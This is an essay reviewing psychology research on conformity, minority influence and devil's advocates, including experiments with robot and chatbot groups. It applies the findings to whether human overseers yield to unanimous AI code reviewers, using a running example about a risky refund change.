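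The researchers then asked five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics. The confederates all answered "yes" in some sessions and "no" in others, and their answers made a large difference:

| Should they have more power or freedom? | "Yes" after the group said yes | "Yes" after the group said no |
|---|---|---|
| The federal government | 27% | 3% |
| Trade unions | 72% | 29% |
| The employers' association | 44% | 6% |
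| Citizens | 81% | 33% |
| Companies | 46% | 8% |

The average gap is 38 percentage points. Franzen and Mader compare this with the 33% error rate on the lines and conclude that group pressure affects opinions about as strongly. But the error rate measures how far one group moved people from an answer almost all of them would have given alone, while the political gap adds the effect of a group that said "yes" to the effect of one that said "no". If the two effects were equal, each group would have moved about 19 people in 100. The questions were also general, and some participants may never have thought about them before.

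Of the five broad personality traits that psychologists usually test, only openness to experience was linked to less conformity. Intelligence, self-esteem and the need for approval had no clear relationship with conformity in the sample as a whole. The personality test had only two questions per trait, so it might have missed weaker links. Still, these results give employers little basis for using a questionnaire to pick overseers who would resist conforming.

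### Paying people to be right

Asch did not reward subjects for correct answers or penalize them for wrong ones. An overseer may lose a bonus or a job over a mistake, so how far these results apply to overseers depends partly on how incentives affect conformity.

Franzen and Mader paid half of their participants an extra franc for every correct line judgement. These participants averaged 1.47 wrong answers out of six (25%), compared with 1.97 (33%) for those without the bonus. They still followed the group on a quarter of their answers, even though the task was easy and they had a financial reason to trust their eyes. One franc is a small reward, and a larger one might have reduced errors further.

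Payment can increase conformity when a task is hard. Franzen and Mader summarise a 1996 study by Baron and colleagues, who gave 90 participants eyewitness tasks, such as picking a man out of a line-up, alongside two confederates who agreed on wrong answers. Some participants could win $20 if they finished in the top 12% for accuracy. The prize cut conformity roughly in half, to 15%, on the easy version of the tasks, but people who could win it conformed more than those who couldn't on the hard version.

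Bhanot and Williamson (2020) found a similar result in an online quiz. They gave 391 people 60 multiple-choice trivia questions and showed them the most popular answer to each. The reward for a correct answer was set at random for each question, from nothing to $3. People picked the popular answer more often when the reward was larger.

All these results can be reconciled if payment makes people try harder to be right, although Franzen and Mader say their result casts doubt on the studies in which payment increased conformity. People who can see which line matches do best by saying so, while people who barely remember a face or don't know a capital city do best by using whatever evidence is available, including other people's answers. However, the hard version of the eyewitness task had few participants, and other payment studies, on stock prices and numerical estimates, had conflicting results.

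The engineer's problem is more like the hard eyewitness task, because she suspects a fault but can't see it. If her employer raises the penalty for mistakes, she may look harder for the second server, or she may decide that following the three reviewers is safer than trusting her hunch. The penalty is more likely to help if she has some way to check her hunch.

### When nobody hears the answer

Public and private answers give researchers a way to separate normative influence from informational influence, because yielding that stops in private was probably social.

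Asch had 14 subjects write down their answers while the confederates still gave theirs aloud. He arranged for each subject to arrive late, then said there was no room left in the spoken part of the experiment. Errors fell to 12.5%, a third of the usual rate, and no subject followed the majority when it chose the most inaccurate line. But the answers were not fully private, since all but one of the subjects assumed that the experimenter would later compare them with the group's.

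Privacy has made less difference in some other experiments. Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, cite an experiment by Abrams and colleagues (1990) in which people conformed on 58% of trials in public and 33% in private. They also report that conformity fell by only 16% when Deutsch and Gerard made answers anonymous. The share of conformity that disappears in private therefore ranges from about a sixth to two-thirds. Differences in method may explain part of this range. Sowden and colleagues note that someone who writes their answers while everybody else speaks may feel like an outsider and deliberately resist the group.

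Their own experiment avoids that problem by having each participant type some answers and speak others. Each participant sat with three confederates and judged how light a grey square was on a scale from 0 to 100. The confederates always answered aloud, and their wrong answers were about 15 points off. The researchers measured how far each participant moved towards the wrong value, compared with rounds in which the confederates were right.

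The shift was 1.5 points in private and 4.3 in public, so about a third of the effect remained when the others couldn't hear the answer. With two confederates instead of three, the public shift was 3.3 points. The private shift is small compared with the confederates' error of 15 points, and looks more like a slight adjustment than giving in. The study covered only 21 women, most of them young, so the researchers couldn't establish whether the social part of the effect was larger than the informational part.

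In most of these experiments, the people who disagreed with the subject also heard the subject's answer. In the engineer's case, the AI reviewers disagree with her, but her colleague and her manager see what she decides. Keeping her decision from those two might relieve the social pressure, but it would also make her harder to hold to account. It would accomplish nothing to hide it from the reviewers. The private results suggest that she would still yield somewhat even if no one saw her decision, because she would still wonder whether the reviewers were right.

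### Groups on a screen

Overseers mostly read others' verdicts on a screen, often after everyone else has finished. In the few studies that compare the two settings directly, people conformed less online than in person. Capuano and Chekroun describe one by Cinnirella and Green (2007), who gave Asch's task to 71 students in Britain. The students conformed least when there was no group, more when they communicated with the group by computer, and most when they met it face to face. Kosloff and colleagues (2017) found the same difference between online and face-to-face groups when students rated how funny cartoons were.

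Other studies show people the answers of a group that has supposedly already finished the task. Sowden and colleagues report that this produces weaker conformity than live interaction. An overseer who opens a completed set of AI reviews is in much the same position, except that the AI reviewers may be able to reply.

Video conveys more of other people's presence than text does. In *Online Moral Conformity*, Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn (2023) asked 120 adults on Zoom to judge moral dilemmas. Some answered with only the experimenter present. Others answered aloud, with cameras on, after four confederates posing as participants. On eight dilemmas, the confederates unanimously took the side that most people had rejected in earlier research. Four other dilemmas were fillers, included to make the group seem less suspicious.

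In one dilemma, a clinic has a single dialysis machine. A woman will die if the staff interrupt her 24-hour session, while two other patients may suffer serious nausea if they miss theirs. Only 5% of the people who answered alone found it acceptable to stop the woman's treatment, compared with 23% of those who had heard four others accept it. In another dilemma, a doctor could save five patients by taking the organs of a healthy young man against his will. Nobody who answered alone found this acceptable, but 15% did after hearing the group accept it.

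Answers shifted towards the confederates on all eight dilemmas, by 14 percentage points on average. The shift was statistically significant on four dilemmas, but would be significant on only three after a standard correction for running eight tests. The researchers had expected more conformity than Asch found, because moral dilemmas are complex and subjective. They seem to have found less, although the figures aren't strictly comparable. The study had no in-person group, so it shows that the effect exists over video but not how much video weakens it. The researchers also didn't ask participants for a private judgement, so some who accepted the doctor's plan aloud may not have agreed with it.

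Group pressure through text may be even weaker on moral questions. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues cite Lisciandra and colleagues (2013), who found conformity when people answered moral questions aloud with a group, but none when they read the group's answers on a screen and typed their own. In other studies, written answers from a supposed group were enough to shift people's moral judgements. In one of these, Kelly and colleagues (2017) found that peers' opinions had more influence when they came with rational justifications. AI reviewers nearly always give such justifications, so experiments that show people only votes may underestimate the reviewers' influence.

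Strong convictions offer some protection against majority pressure. In a 2012 experiment that Capuano and Chekroun list, 170 students discussed torture in an online chat. They conformed more in public than in private, but the majority still influenced the opinions they gave afterwards, which suggests that some students changed their minds rather than just going along. Students with strong moral convictions about the issue conformed less both in public and in private.

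Anonymity did little to prevent conformity in an early study of political opinions. Franzen and Mader report that Crutchfield (1955) had people anonymously judge a statement that society may suspend free speech whenever it feels threatened. Of the 50 people who saw that a group agreed with the statement, 58% endorsed it, compared with 19% of the 40 who answered alone. This effect was larger than the one Asch found with a group in the same room. The samples were small and the study took place during the Cold War, so the exact size of the effect may not hold today.

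Whether people conform less online therefore seems to depend on the task. They do when they can see the answer, as with the lines, or have an immediate reaction of their own, as with the cartoons. For moral questions, the results conflict. When people hold an opinion loosely or don't know a fact, a group can influence them considerably even online, because its answer is useful information or at least looks like it. Much of an overseer's work involves facts she can't easily check, so she can't count on being online to protect her from a group's influence.

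### How often people resist

Some psychologists say the usual account of Asch's work emphasises conformity when it should emphasise independence. Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, argues that journals, textbooks and the media favour findings that make people look weak or cruel. He objects that Asch's mixed result became famous as a demonstration of conformity, although about two-thirds of the answers on critical trials were independent. Jarrett (2015), in *Textbook coverage of this classic social psychology study has become increasingly biased*, wrote that the studies "arguably showed the power of people's independence".

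In Asch's experiments, only six of 123 subjects went along with the majority every time, so 95% defied it at least once. Asch wrote that the facts on the cards affected the answers more than the majority did.

Hodges and Geyer (2006) questioned whether yielding was a failure. In their view, subjects were trying to be truthful while also showing trust in the other people and keeping good relations with them. Someone who usually reports what she sees but occasionally goes along with the group can make her disagreement known without implying that everyone else is blind or lying.

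Trusting the majority was a reasonable response. If a subject and each opponent judge such lines correctly 99% of the time, and their errors are independent, then by Bayes' rule one opponent should reduce the subject's confidence from 99% to 50%, and a second should reduce it to about 1%. Asch's subjects erred only 3.6% of the time against one opponent and 13.6% against two, so by that standard they were very stubborn. The calculation leaves out a lot, since someone who clearly sees a large difference should be more confident than their average accuracy suggests, and people who answer aloud in turn aren't independent, but it does show that taking the majority seriously wasn't a sign of weakness.

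Hodges and Geyer's account is a better fit for the 35 subjects who erred one to three times than for the 35 who erred eight times or more. Repeating the group's mistake in most rounds hardly seems like a polite way of telling the truth. Some of those subjects told Asch they had tried to hide what they took to be a defect in themselves.

The critics' point matters more for conclusions about human nature than for oversight. Giving way once or twice out of courtesy does no damage in a psychology experiment, but an overseer who does the same may let a dangerous change through, and the changes she stopped earlier don't make up for it. Even at the 25% average from the strict replications, an overseer would give up one correct objection in four, on a task that people working alone almost never get wrong.

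The critics are right, though, that a typical rate is a poor guide to how a particular overseer will behave. Asch's subjects gave in to the incorrect majority about 37% of the time overall, but the 29 most independent people never did, and the 35 who yielded most did so at least two-thirds of the time. Personality tests barely predict who will resist, and people underestimate how often they conform, so an employer could probably identify those people only by watching what overseers do when they disagree.

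## How a dissenting minority changes minds

An overseer who stands by her objection may also influence other reviewers. The engineer might persuade them that the refund change is unsafe. Even if she persuades nobody, her objection might make them examine the change more thoroughly, and one of them might discover the separate queues or some other fault. She could benefit in the same way when somebody else objects to a change she was about to approve.

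A dissenter can persuade other people, which only helps if she is right. She can also prompt them to think more widely, which could help even if she is wrong. Psychologists have studied both effects in groups of people. Serge Moscovici in Paris began the research on persuasion, and Charlan Nemeth at Berkeley led much of the research on wider thinking.

### Blue slides and green answers

Moscovici believed that research on conformity explained how groups preserve agreement but not how they change their minds. *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) traces his question to the history of science: how can someone with no authority or credibility sometimes convince everyone else, as Galileo did? He answered that a minority that consistently holds its view and refuses to compromise creates a conflict that the majority can't easily ignore.

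Moscovici and two colleagues tested this in 1969 with something like Asch's experiment in reverse. Four participants and two confederates first took a test showing that everyone had normal colour vision. They then named the colours of a series of blue slides that differed only in brightness. In some groups, the confederates called every slide green. In others, they said green two-thirds of the time and blue otherwise. Control groups had no confederates and answered privately. The teaching page *Moscovici et al 1969* gives 172 participants and 36 slides.

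In 1976, Moscovici and Lage repeated the experiment and added groups in which four confederates faced two participants. Butera and colleagues report how often the participants said green:

| Confederates in a group of six | 1969 | 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| Two, inconsistent | 1.25% | 0.75% |
| Two, always "green" | 8.42% | 10.07% |
| Four, inconsistent | not tested | 12.07% |
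| Four, always "green" | not tested | 40.16% |

In 1969, the consistent minority led people to answer "green" on an average of about three of the 36 slides. That is a small effect, and the consistent majority in 1976 had about four times as much influence. But the inconsistent minorities had no measurable effect. Majorities also lost most of their influence when they were inconsistent, so four inconsistent people had only slightly more influence than two consistent ones.

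A minority can be consistent by following a pattern rather than repeating one answer. In a 1974 experiment by Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki, participants could name more than one colour per slide. Some confederates said green for bright slides and green-blue for dim ones, or the other way round. They seemed more confident than confederates who said green every time, and they had more influence. An overseer who objects to everything may therefore have less influence than one who follows a visible rule, such as objecting whenever a change removes a lock.

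### Moscovici's theory of conversion

After the slides, participants in the 1969 experiment took a supposedly unrelated test alone, in which they named the colours of discs ranging from blue to green. Those who had sat with a consistent minority started calling the discs green earlier than the control group. According to Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, this shift was more common among people who hadn't given in during the group session than among those who had. In 1976, only the consistent minority produced the shift. The consistent majority strongly affected what people said in the group but had no effect on the later test.

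Moscovici explained these results with his conversion theory. When a majority disagrees with someone, she worries about why her answer differs from theirs and pays little attention to the slide itself. She may go along with them, but her perception stays the same. When a minority disagrees with her, she at first assumes that it is wrong. If it persists, she begins to wonder what it can see, and she examines the slide to find out. She may come to accept some of the minority's view without saying so, because she doesn't want to look deviant. Moscovici called this private change conversion, as distinct from the compliance that majorities produce, and thought that people often don't show it or even notice it.

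The theory matters for oversight if people respond to a panel of AI systems as they do to a human majority. If majorities only get people to agree publicly, without changing their private views, a company can recover the objections its overseers withheld by asking them confidentially.

### The dispute over after-images

Moscovici and Personnaz conceded that people might have called the discs green only because they had heard the word so often, so they looked for a measure that didn't depend on repeating the confederates' answer. Someone who stares at a coloured slide and then at a white screen sees an after-image in the complementary colour, which is yellow-orange after blue and red-purple after green. If a minority changed how people saw a blue slide, the after-image should move towards red-purple.

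Their first experiment had 46 participants, all women at the University of Paris who didn't know how after-images work. Each sat with one confederate and went through four phases:

1. Both privately wrote down the colours of the slide and the after-image. The experimenter then said that either 81.8% or 18.2% of earlier participants had seen green, so the confederate seemed to represent a majority or a minority. A control group received no such information.
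2. The confederate called the slide green aloud 15 times, and the participant answered after her each time. In the control group, both answered privately.
3. Both judged the slide and the after-image privately again.
4. The confederate left, and the participant made the same judgements alone.

Few participants ever said "green", but their after-images shifted towards red-purple when the confederate seemed to represent a minority rather than a majority. The shift was clearest after she had left. A second experiment with 14 people in each condition gave similar results. On a nine-point scale from yellow to purple, the average rose from 5.10 to 6.59 in the minority condition and fell from 5.06 to 4.71 in the majority condition.

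Moscovici and Personnaz called their finding "more suggestive than it is firmly established", and other researchers soon got different results. Butera and colleagues describe several attempts to repeat the study. Doms and Van Avermaet (1980) found the shift with majorities as well as minorities. Sorrentino, King and Leo (1980) found it only among participants who were suspicious of the experiment.

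Martin (1995) suggested a simple explanation. The original slide contained a good deal of green light, so people who looked at it more closely would see more green. He repeated the experiment with a pure blue slide, and the after-images moved in the opposite direction, whether the confederate represented a majority or a minority. A strange answer seems to have made people look harder, regardless of how many others supposedly agreed with it.

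Moscovici and Personnaz had already replied to Doms and Van Avermaet in a note at the end of their own article. They pointed out that the replication had confirmed the minority effect. The majority effect had appeared when the confederate left, and they argued that a source's departure can change its influence whether it represents a majority or a minority. They also wrote that "there are limits to what the laboratory can say against reality", which is a weak defence because their own finding came from a laboratory. Their argument about the departure was reasonable, but it doesn't explain Martin's later result with the blue slide.

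Martin's explanation is fairly encouraging for oversight, because the engineer only needs to get her colleagues to look harder, not to change how they perceive the code. They do have to look in the right place, which in the refund case includes the list of servers.

### One process or two

Other critics rejected the idea that majorities and minorities exert influence in different ways. Latané and Wolf (1981) argued that influence depends on features such as the number and power of the people who exert it, with each additional person adding less than the one before. On this view, a minority has the same kind of influence as a majority, only weaker. Butera and colleagues note that later work questioned the exact curve they proposed for this diminishing effect, which in most studies fitted the data no better than a straight line.

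Mackie (1987) disputed the claim that majorities don't change people's private beliefs. Participants listened to two people argue for and against the United States maintaining a military balance in the Western hemisphere, with four equally persuasive arguments on each side. They then learned which side most students supported. People who disagreed with the majority moved towards it in their private answers, including on a related question, and the change lasted at least a week. The change was also associated with how much they had thought about the majority's arguments.

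David and Turner argue that influence depends on whether people see the source as part of their own group. In their 1996 experiments, people rejected messages from an outside group, whether that group was a majority or a minority. Within their own group, as Moscovici predicted, majorities had more influence in public and immediately, while minorities had more in private and later.

Supporters of the two-process view responded with new experiments and a narrower claim. Tafani and colleagues (2003) studied how people define drugs and found that a majority had more influence on what people said openly, while a minority had more influence on their private views, an effect that lasted at least ten days. Martin and Hewstone (2008) proposed that minorities prompt more thought than majorities only when a topic matters moderately to people. If it matters little, people follow the majority without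 much thought, and if it matters a lot, they examine both groups' arguments.

Of these studies, one by Mugny (1984) seems closest to an overseer's problem. In a task like Asch's, a majority influenced participants' open answers and a minority influenced their indirect ones, as Moscovici would expect. Mugny then told other participants that the task involved optical illusions, and used a ruler to show them that lines which looked different were the same length. After this warning, the majority influenced both kinds of answer and the minority influenced neither. People who know that their eyes can deceive them have good reason to trust the majority. Software reviewers also know that a change can look dangerous and be harmless, so a unanimous panel could well change both the engineer's answer and her belief.

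### What 97 experiments found

Wood and four colleagues combined 97 experiments on minority influence in a 1994 meta-analysis. Wood, Pool and colleagues (1996), in *Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence*, summarise its results for three kinds of measure:

- **Public:** people give their opinion on the issue to the source that tried to influence them.
- **Direct private:** they give it in private.
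- **Indirect private:** they answer a related question without noticing the connection. If the message blamed companies for pollution, for example, the researchers might ask whether individuals are mainly responsible.

On both direct measures, people who had heard from a minority agreed with it a little to moderately more than people who had heard no message. On the indirect measure, they agreed with it significantly more than on the direct ones. Majorities had more influence than minorities on both direct measures, but their influence didn't differ on the indirect one.

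These results support only half of Moscovici's theory. Minorities do have more hidden than open influence, but majorities also change what people think in private. A company that relies on confidential questions to recover lost objections will probably miss some.

Minorities also influenced people's public answers about as much as their private answers to direct questions, so people weren't just afraid of being seen to agree with them. Wood and colleagues infer that people don't want to side with a disreputable minority even in private. This reluctance appeared when researchers described the minority as an unusual social group, such as an international feminist organisation, but not when they described it only as a percentage, such as 18% of the population. If the engineer's colleagues think of her as the person who always distrusts AI, a secret vote won't necessarily make them consider her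 objection fairly.

### Persuading fellow reviewers

How the engineer objects may also matter. Mugny (1982) had participants read the views of minority groups, such as ecologists and antimilitarists, in either absolute or more qualified terms. The qualified version usually had more open influence, although participants considered both versions equally consistent. On indirect measures, the two versions generally had similar influence. Some studies found that a rigid minority pushed people further from its position. The engineer should probably keep insisting that two refunds could go through, but be flexible about how likely this is and how to prevent it.

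All these experiments test whether a minority can persuade other people, which is what a dissenting overseer would have to do with her fellow reviewers. The minority in the colour experiments was wrong and gave no reasons, whereas the engineer is right and might find proof, so she could do better. But the participants could see the slides for themselves, while her colleagues may be relying on the AI panel. Even if she influences them, the effect may come too late. A colleague who starts to doubt the change ten days after the shop installs it can't prevent the first double refunds, so the engineer needs the power to delay approval while others reconsider.

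### Whether dissent makes people think more widely

Nemeth's *Minority Influence Theory* describes how her research moved from persuasion to divergent thinking, which means considering several approaches to a problem instead of only the one proposed. Her theory is that people who face a majority feel stressed, assume it is right and concentrate on its answer. A minority causes less stress because people assume it is wrong, but its persistence makes them look at more sides of the question.

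Nemeth and Wachtler (1983) tested this with hidden figures. Participants in groups of six saw a standard figure and had to say which of six more complex drawings contained it. Three of the drawings contained it, one of them obviously. Either a majority of four confederates or a minority of two picked the obvious drawing and one difficult drawing, which was correct in some groups and wrong in others. Participants copied a majority's answers more often than a minority's. Those who heard a minority found more correct drawings that nobody had mentioned, even when the minority was wrong. They didn't pick more wrong drawings, so they weren't just guessing more.

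Some results in Martin and Hewstone's *Minority influence and optimal problem-solving* contradicted Nemeth's theory. Participants read a problem with one of three solutions, then solved a second problem with a similar structure.

Nemeth mostly measured what individuals thought. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) tested whether disagreement improves a group's decision. Groups of three students chose a pilot for an airline from four candidates. One candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, while each of the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. But each student saw only part of this information, selected so that the best candidate looked worse than the rest. The group had to pool what its members knew to find the right answer. Each student first chose alone, and the researchers used those choices to form the groups.

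| Members' first choices | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Different candidates, all wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Different candidates, one of them right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

All 19 groups whose members had the full information from the start chose correctly. When members lacked the full information and all started out wrong, disagreement among them more than tripled the success rate, although the difference was only just statistically significant. It made no difference whether one person disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other. Groups that started out disagreeing talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that started out agreeing.

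The refund change has a similar structure, because the reviewers have the code and somebody else at the company presumably knows about the separate queues. But these figures probably overstate how much dissent would help in everyday reviews. The researchers designed the task so that first impressions were misleading, which gave a longer discussion a lot to correct. When an AI panel is usually right, much of the extra discussion will only confirm its verdict. The researchers also couldn't assign students to groups entirely at random. An earlier study by Stasser and Titus (1985) found no benefit from disagreement, as the success rate was 12% with it and 24% without it. However, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues say that the study's method of creating disagreement worked poorly.

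These experiments test whether a dissenting voice helps other people think. They apply best to an overseer who agrees with the panel and then hears an objection. The engineer already disagrees with the panel, so hearing another dissenter would help her less, though it may give her courage. Butera and colleagues mention research in which people who had watched a consistent minority were later better at resisting a majority.

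### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

If dissent helps people think, an organisation might appoint someone to dissent, as the Catholic Church did in 1587 when it introduced a devil's advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood. Nemeth doubted that an appointed dissenter could replace real disagreement. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), a first-person account of the research, describes two experiments on the question.

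In the first, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and used computers to discuss how much compensation an injured person should receive. Every participant favoured a sum below $150,000. The replies they read came from a script, in which two members of the group agreed with the participant. The third either agreed as well, sincerely argued for a large sum, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

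Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position, which is the opposite of what the technique is meant to do.

The second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group either didn't know the devil's advocate's real opinion, knew that she disagreed with what she was arguing, or knew that she believed it. After eight rounds of discussing a management problem, participants suggested as many solutions as they could. They came up with more solutions, and more creative ones, only after sincere dissent. The devil's advocate who openly believed her own arguments did no better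 than the other two, although she differed from the sincere dissenter only in that the experimenter had asked her to play the role.

In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests this may be because people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

Other researchers are more positive about devil's advocates. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews, from 1990 and 1996, which concluded that such techniques improve group decisions. *Who Plays Devil's Advocate?* (McIntyre, Hales and Moon, 2026) treats the benefit as established. These findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Nemeth and colleagues, who measured thoughts and suggestions rather than correct decisions. A devil's advocate might improve a decision by making the discussion more orderly, even if nobody thinks more creatively.

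An AI reviewer told to object looks more like a devil's advocate than a sincere dissenter. Nemeth's participants read identical arguments on a screen but reacted differently depending on why they thought the writer was making those arguments. Overseers might likewise dismiss an AI system's objection if they know it had to produce one, although the dissenters in these experiments were all presented as human.

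## Conversations with groups of robots and chatbots

The people in the experiments on majorities and minorities all thought they were disagreeing with other people. A panel of AI systems might influence the engineer less than a human group would, because the engineer doesn't need its approval, or more, because people often expect machines to know a lot. Researchers first tested this with robots that only announced their answers. More recent experiments use chatbots, which can also argue.

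### Robots in place of Asch's confederates

Brandstetter and colleagues (2014) repeated Asch's line task with four humanoid robots that all gave the same wrong answer in certain rounds, and also tested people on verb tenses. According to *Humans Conform to Robots* (Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues, 2018), participants in that study conformed to human actors but not measurably to the robots. Shiomi and Hagita (2016) also failed to produce conformity on the line task, even when their robots looked at one another before answering to seem more like a group.

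*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) found the same result with adults but not with children. Gizmodo reports that 60 adults did the task alone, with three other people or with three robots, and that the groups were unanimously wrong in two of every three tests. The adults often followed the people but resisted the robots. Children aged seven to nine conformed to the robots, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots' answers. If each card had two wrong lines, as Asch's did, children who had just misjudged the lengths would have matched the robots about half the time.

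Salomons and colleagues suspected that adults resisted because they could see that the robots were wrong, so they chose a card game without an obvious answer. In each of 20 rounds, the participant heard a word, such as "irony", and picked which of six drawings fitted it best. A screen then showed how many players had chosen each drawing, without names, and the participant could switch before hearing the correct answer. In six rounds, three small robots unanimously picked a plausible drawing that the participant had not chosen.

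The 15 participants who saw the robots' first answers switched to them 29% of the time. Another 15 played without seeing those answers and switched to the same drawings 6% of the time. Ten people in the first group switched at least once, compared with three in the second.

One round supports the explanation that ambiguity made the difference. When the word was "control", every participant chose a drawing of a hand holding a tornado, and nobody switched. Most participants who saw the robots' answers said they had switched because they thought the robots were better at the game or that a majority was more likely to be right. None cited peer pressure, although they reported feeling more pressure than the other group, so this looks mainly like informational influence.

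Ambiguity can't explain why children followed robots on the line task, and the card game differed from the earlier experiments in other ways, such as having players enter their answers on tablets. Still, the engineer's problem is much closer to the card game, because she can't see whether the shop's servers share a queue.

The game also showed how people react when the robots turn out to be wrong. Participants who switched and were right switched again in the next such round 55% of the time, compared with 29% for those who switched and were wrong. The lower rate was about the same as for people who hadn't switched in the previous round. With only 15 players, these percentages are rough. Overseers also seldom get such prompt feedback. If the engineer approves the refund change, she may not hear about the double payments for weeks, and if she blocks it, she may never find out whether she was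 right.

### One, three or five chatbots

Chatbots can give reasons, so an experiment has to separate the effect of their number from the effect of their arguments. Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, did this by having one, three or five chatbots present the same set of arguments, taking turns when there was more than one. The 94 participants, who knew they were talking to AI, discussed self-driving cars and violent video games. The chatbots agreed with the participant on one topic and disagreed on the other.

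People who faced three chatbots that disagreed with them moved an average of 0.51 points towards the chatbots' view on a six-point scale, while those who faced one moved 0.16 points away from it. Five chatbots didn't shift opinions significantly more than one did, and some participants who faced five moved further away. Song and colleagues suggest that people resisted five chatbots because they felt the group threatened their freedom to decide for themselves, but the researchers didn't measure this. The effect of three chatbots appeared on only one of the two topics, so it may not apply widely.

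More people felt pressure to agree when there were more chatbots:

| Chatbots | Participants who reported pressure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 31 (3%) |
| 3 | 4 of 33 (12%) |
| 5 | 6 of 30 (20%) |

One participant compared the five chatbots to "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of". Another felt like an outsider for a moment when the chatbot hosting the discussion pointed out that the other three agreed. The chatbots in the larger groups also praised one another's points, so part of the pressure may have come from how they behaved rather than how many there were. A code review tool that displays "all three reviewers agree" might have a similar effect on an engineer using it.

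In questionnaires, participants also reported more normative influence from the larger groups. When the chatbots disagreed with the participant, the average rating on a seven-point scale was 2.9 with one chatbot and 3.8 with three or five, which is still slightly below the middle of the scale. The paper gives identical averages for one and five chatbots when they agreed with the participant, so one set of figures may be a copying error. The people who faced five chatbots were about seven years younger on average than the others. Younger people in that group tended to report more pressure, so age could explain part of the increase.

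Informational influence, by contrast, didn't differ significantly with the number of chatbots. The opposing arguments convinced 32% of participants with one chatbot, 27% with three and 36% with five. Song and colleagues think people regard several AI agents as one source repeating itself, which would be sensible if the chatbots ran on the same model.

But the design made this result likely, because the larger groups offered no extra arguments and neither topic had an agreed answer that a majority might know. The engineer's three AI reviewers each give her a different fact about the code, and three facts could easily persuade her more than one would. The experiment therefore shows that chatbots can create normative pressure, but it doesn't rule out informational influence from groups of AI systems.

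Five chatbots had a clearer effect in *The More, the Stronger?* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which people discussed two paintings with either one or five AI agents. Opinions shifted significantly more with five. People may mind pressure less when they are only judging a painting, so the number of agents at which they start to resist probably depends on the subject.

Overseers may also be more likely to give in when they think of the AI systems as part of their own group. In *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* (Feng, Song and colleagues, 2025), discussions with several agents made people more willing to donate. Agents from the participant's own group produced more conformity and a larger increase in donations than agents from another group. A company that presents its AI reviewers as members of the team might therefore make them harder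 to contradict.

### Majorities, minorities and changes of side

Song and colleagues tested only unanimous chatbots. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, also tested what happens when chatbots disagree with one another. They recruited 127 people in Britain and the United States to talk with three chatbots based on GPT-4o, and assigned each person to one of three conditions:

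- **Majority:** all three chatbots opposed the participant throughout.
- **Minority:** one chatbot opposed the participant and two supported them.
- **Spreading dissent:** the conversation began like the minority condition, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

Each participant discussed one question of value, such as whether restaurant customers must always tip, and one factual statement, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family". They gave their opinion on a scale from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100, first alone and then after each of four rounds of messages.

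On the value questions, about one person in ten changed sides at least once, whatever the chatbots did. Opinions shifted much more on the factual questions. The changes in opinion and confidence in the table below are averages after the final round, calculated from the coefficients in Lee and Lee's statistical models.

| Condition | Changed sides at least once | Change in opinion, ignoring direction | Net change against first opinion | Rise in confidence |
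|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 46.3% | 39 points | 16 points | 22 points |
| Minority | 25.6% | 28 points | 14 points | 14 points |
| Spreading dissent | 37.2% | 24 points | 8 points | 28 points |

The differences in how many people changed sides weren't statistically significant, but they may still be real. With just over 40 people per condition, a direct comparison of the majority and minority conditions would miss a true gap of this size about half the time.

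Lee and Lee's main result is that a unanimous majority produced the largest changes of opinion on factual questions. This is true of absolute change, which ignores direction. In signed change, opposite movements cancel out. Suppose the chatbots disagree with two people who both start at +20, and one moves to −20 while the other moves to +50. Their average absolute change is 35 points, but their average signed change is only 5 points towards the chatbots.

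In the experiment's majority condition, about 28 of the 39 points of opinion change went against people's first opinions, and the rest strengthened those opinions. In the minority condition, about 21 of the 28 points went against people's first opinions. The net effect of three opposing chatbots was therefore only about 2.5 points larger than that of one, and net change didn't differ reliably between any of the conditions. Three opposing chatbots changed people's opinions more in total, but the experiment doesn't show that they persuaded more people.

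Participants' comments help explain the movement in both directions. Some found agreement among the chatbots reassuring, while others became suspicious. One wrote that the agreement "looked coordinated or scripted" and wondered why nobody raised a counterpoint. Another participant in the majority condition wrote that all the AIs had agreed with the participant's existing view, although the chatbots were supposed to oppose it. Either that participant misremembered or the chatbots didn't always follow their instructions.

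Even a clear difference in how many people changed sides would have been hard to apply to oversight. Half of the factual statements were false, and the chatbots opposed whatever the participant believed, so a participant who changed sides might have corrected a mistake, such as thinking koalas are bears, or given up a correct answer. Lee and Lee don't report these two kinds of switch separately, so RSR and RAIR can't be calculated from their results. The study also had no group without chatbots to show how often people change their minds just by thinking longer about a question.

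### When AI supporters change sides

The spreading-dissent condition resembles Asch's experiment in which an ally later joined the majority. After two rounds, before either supporter had changed sides, people's average opinion on the factual questions had barely changed. By the end, it had moved 8 points against their first answer. Asch's result would suggest a shift in this direction, but the change over time wasn't statistically significant.

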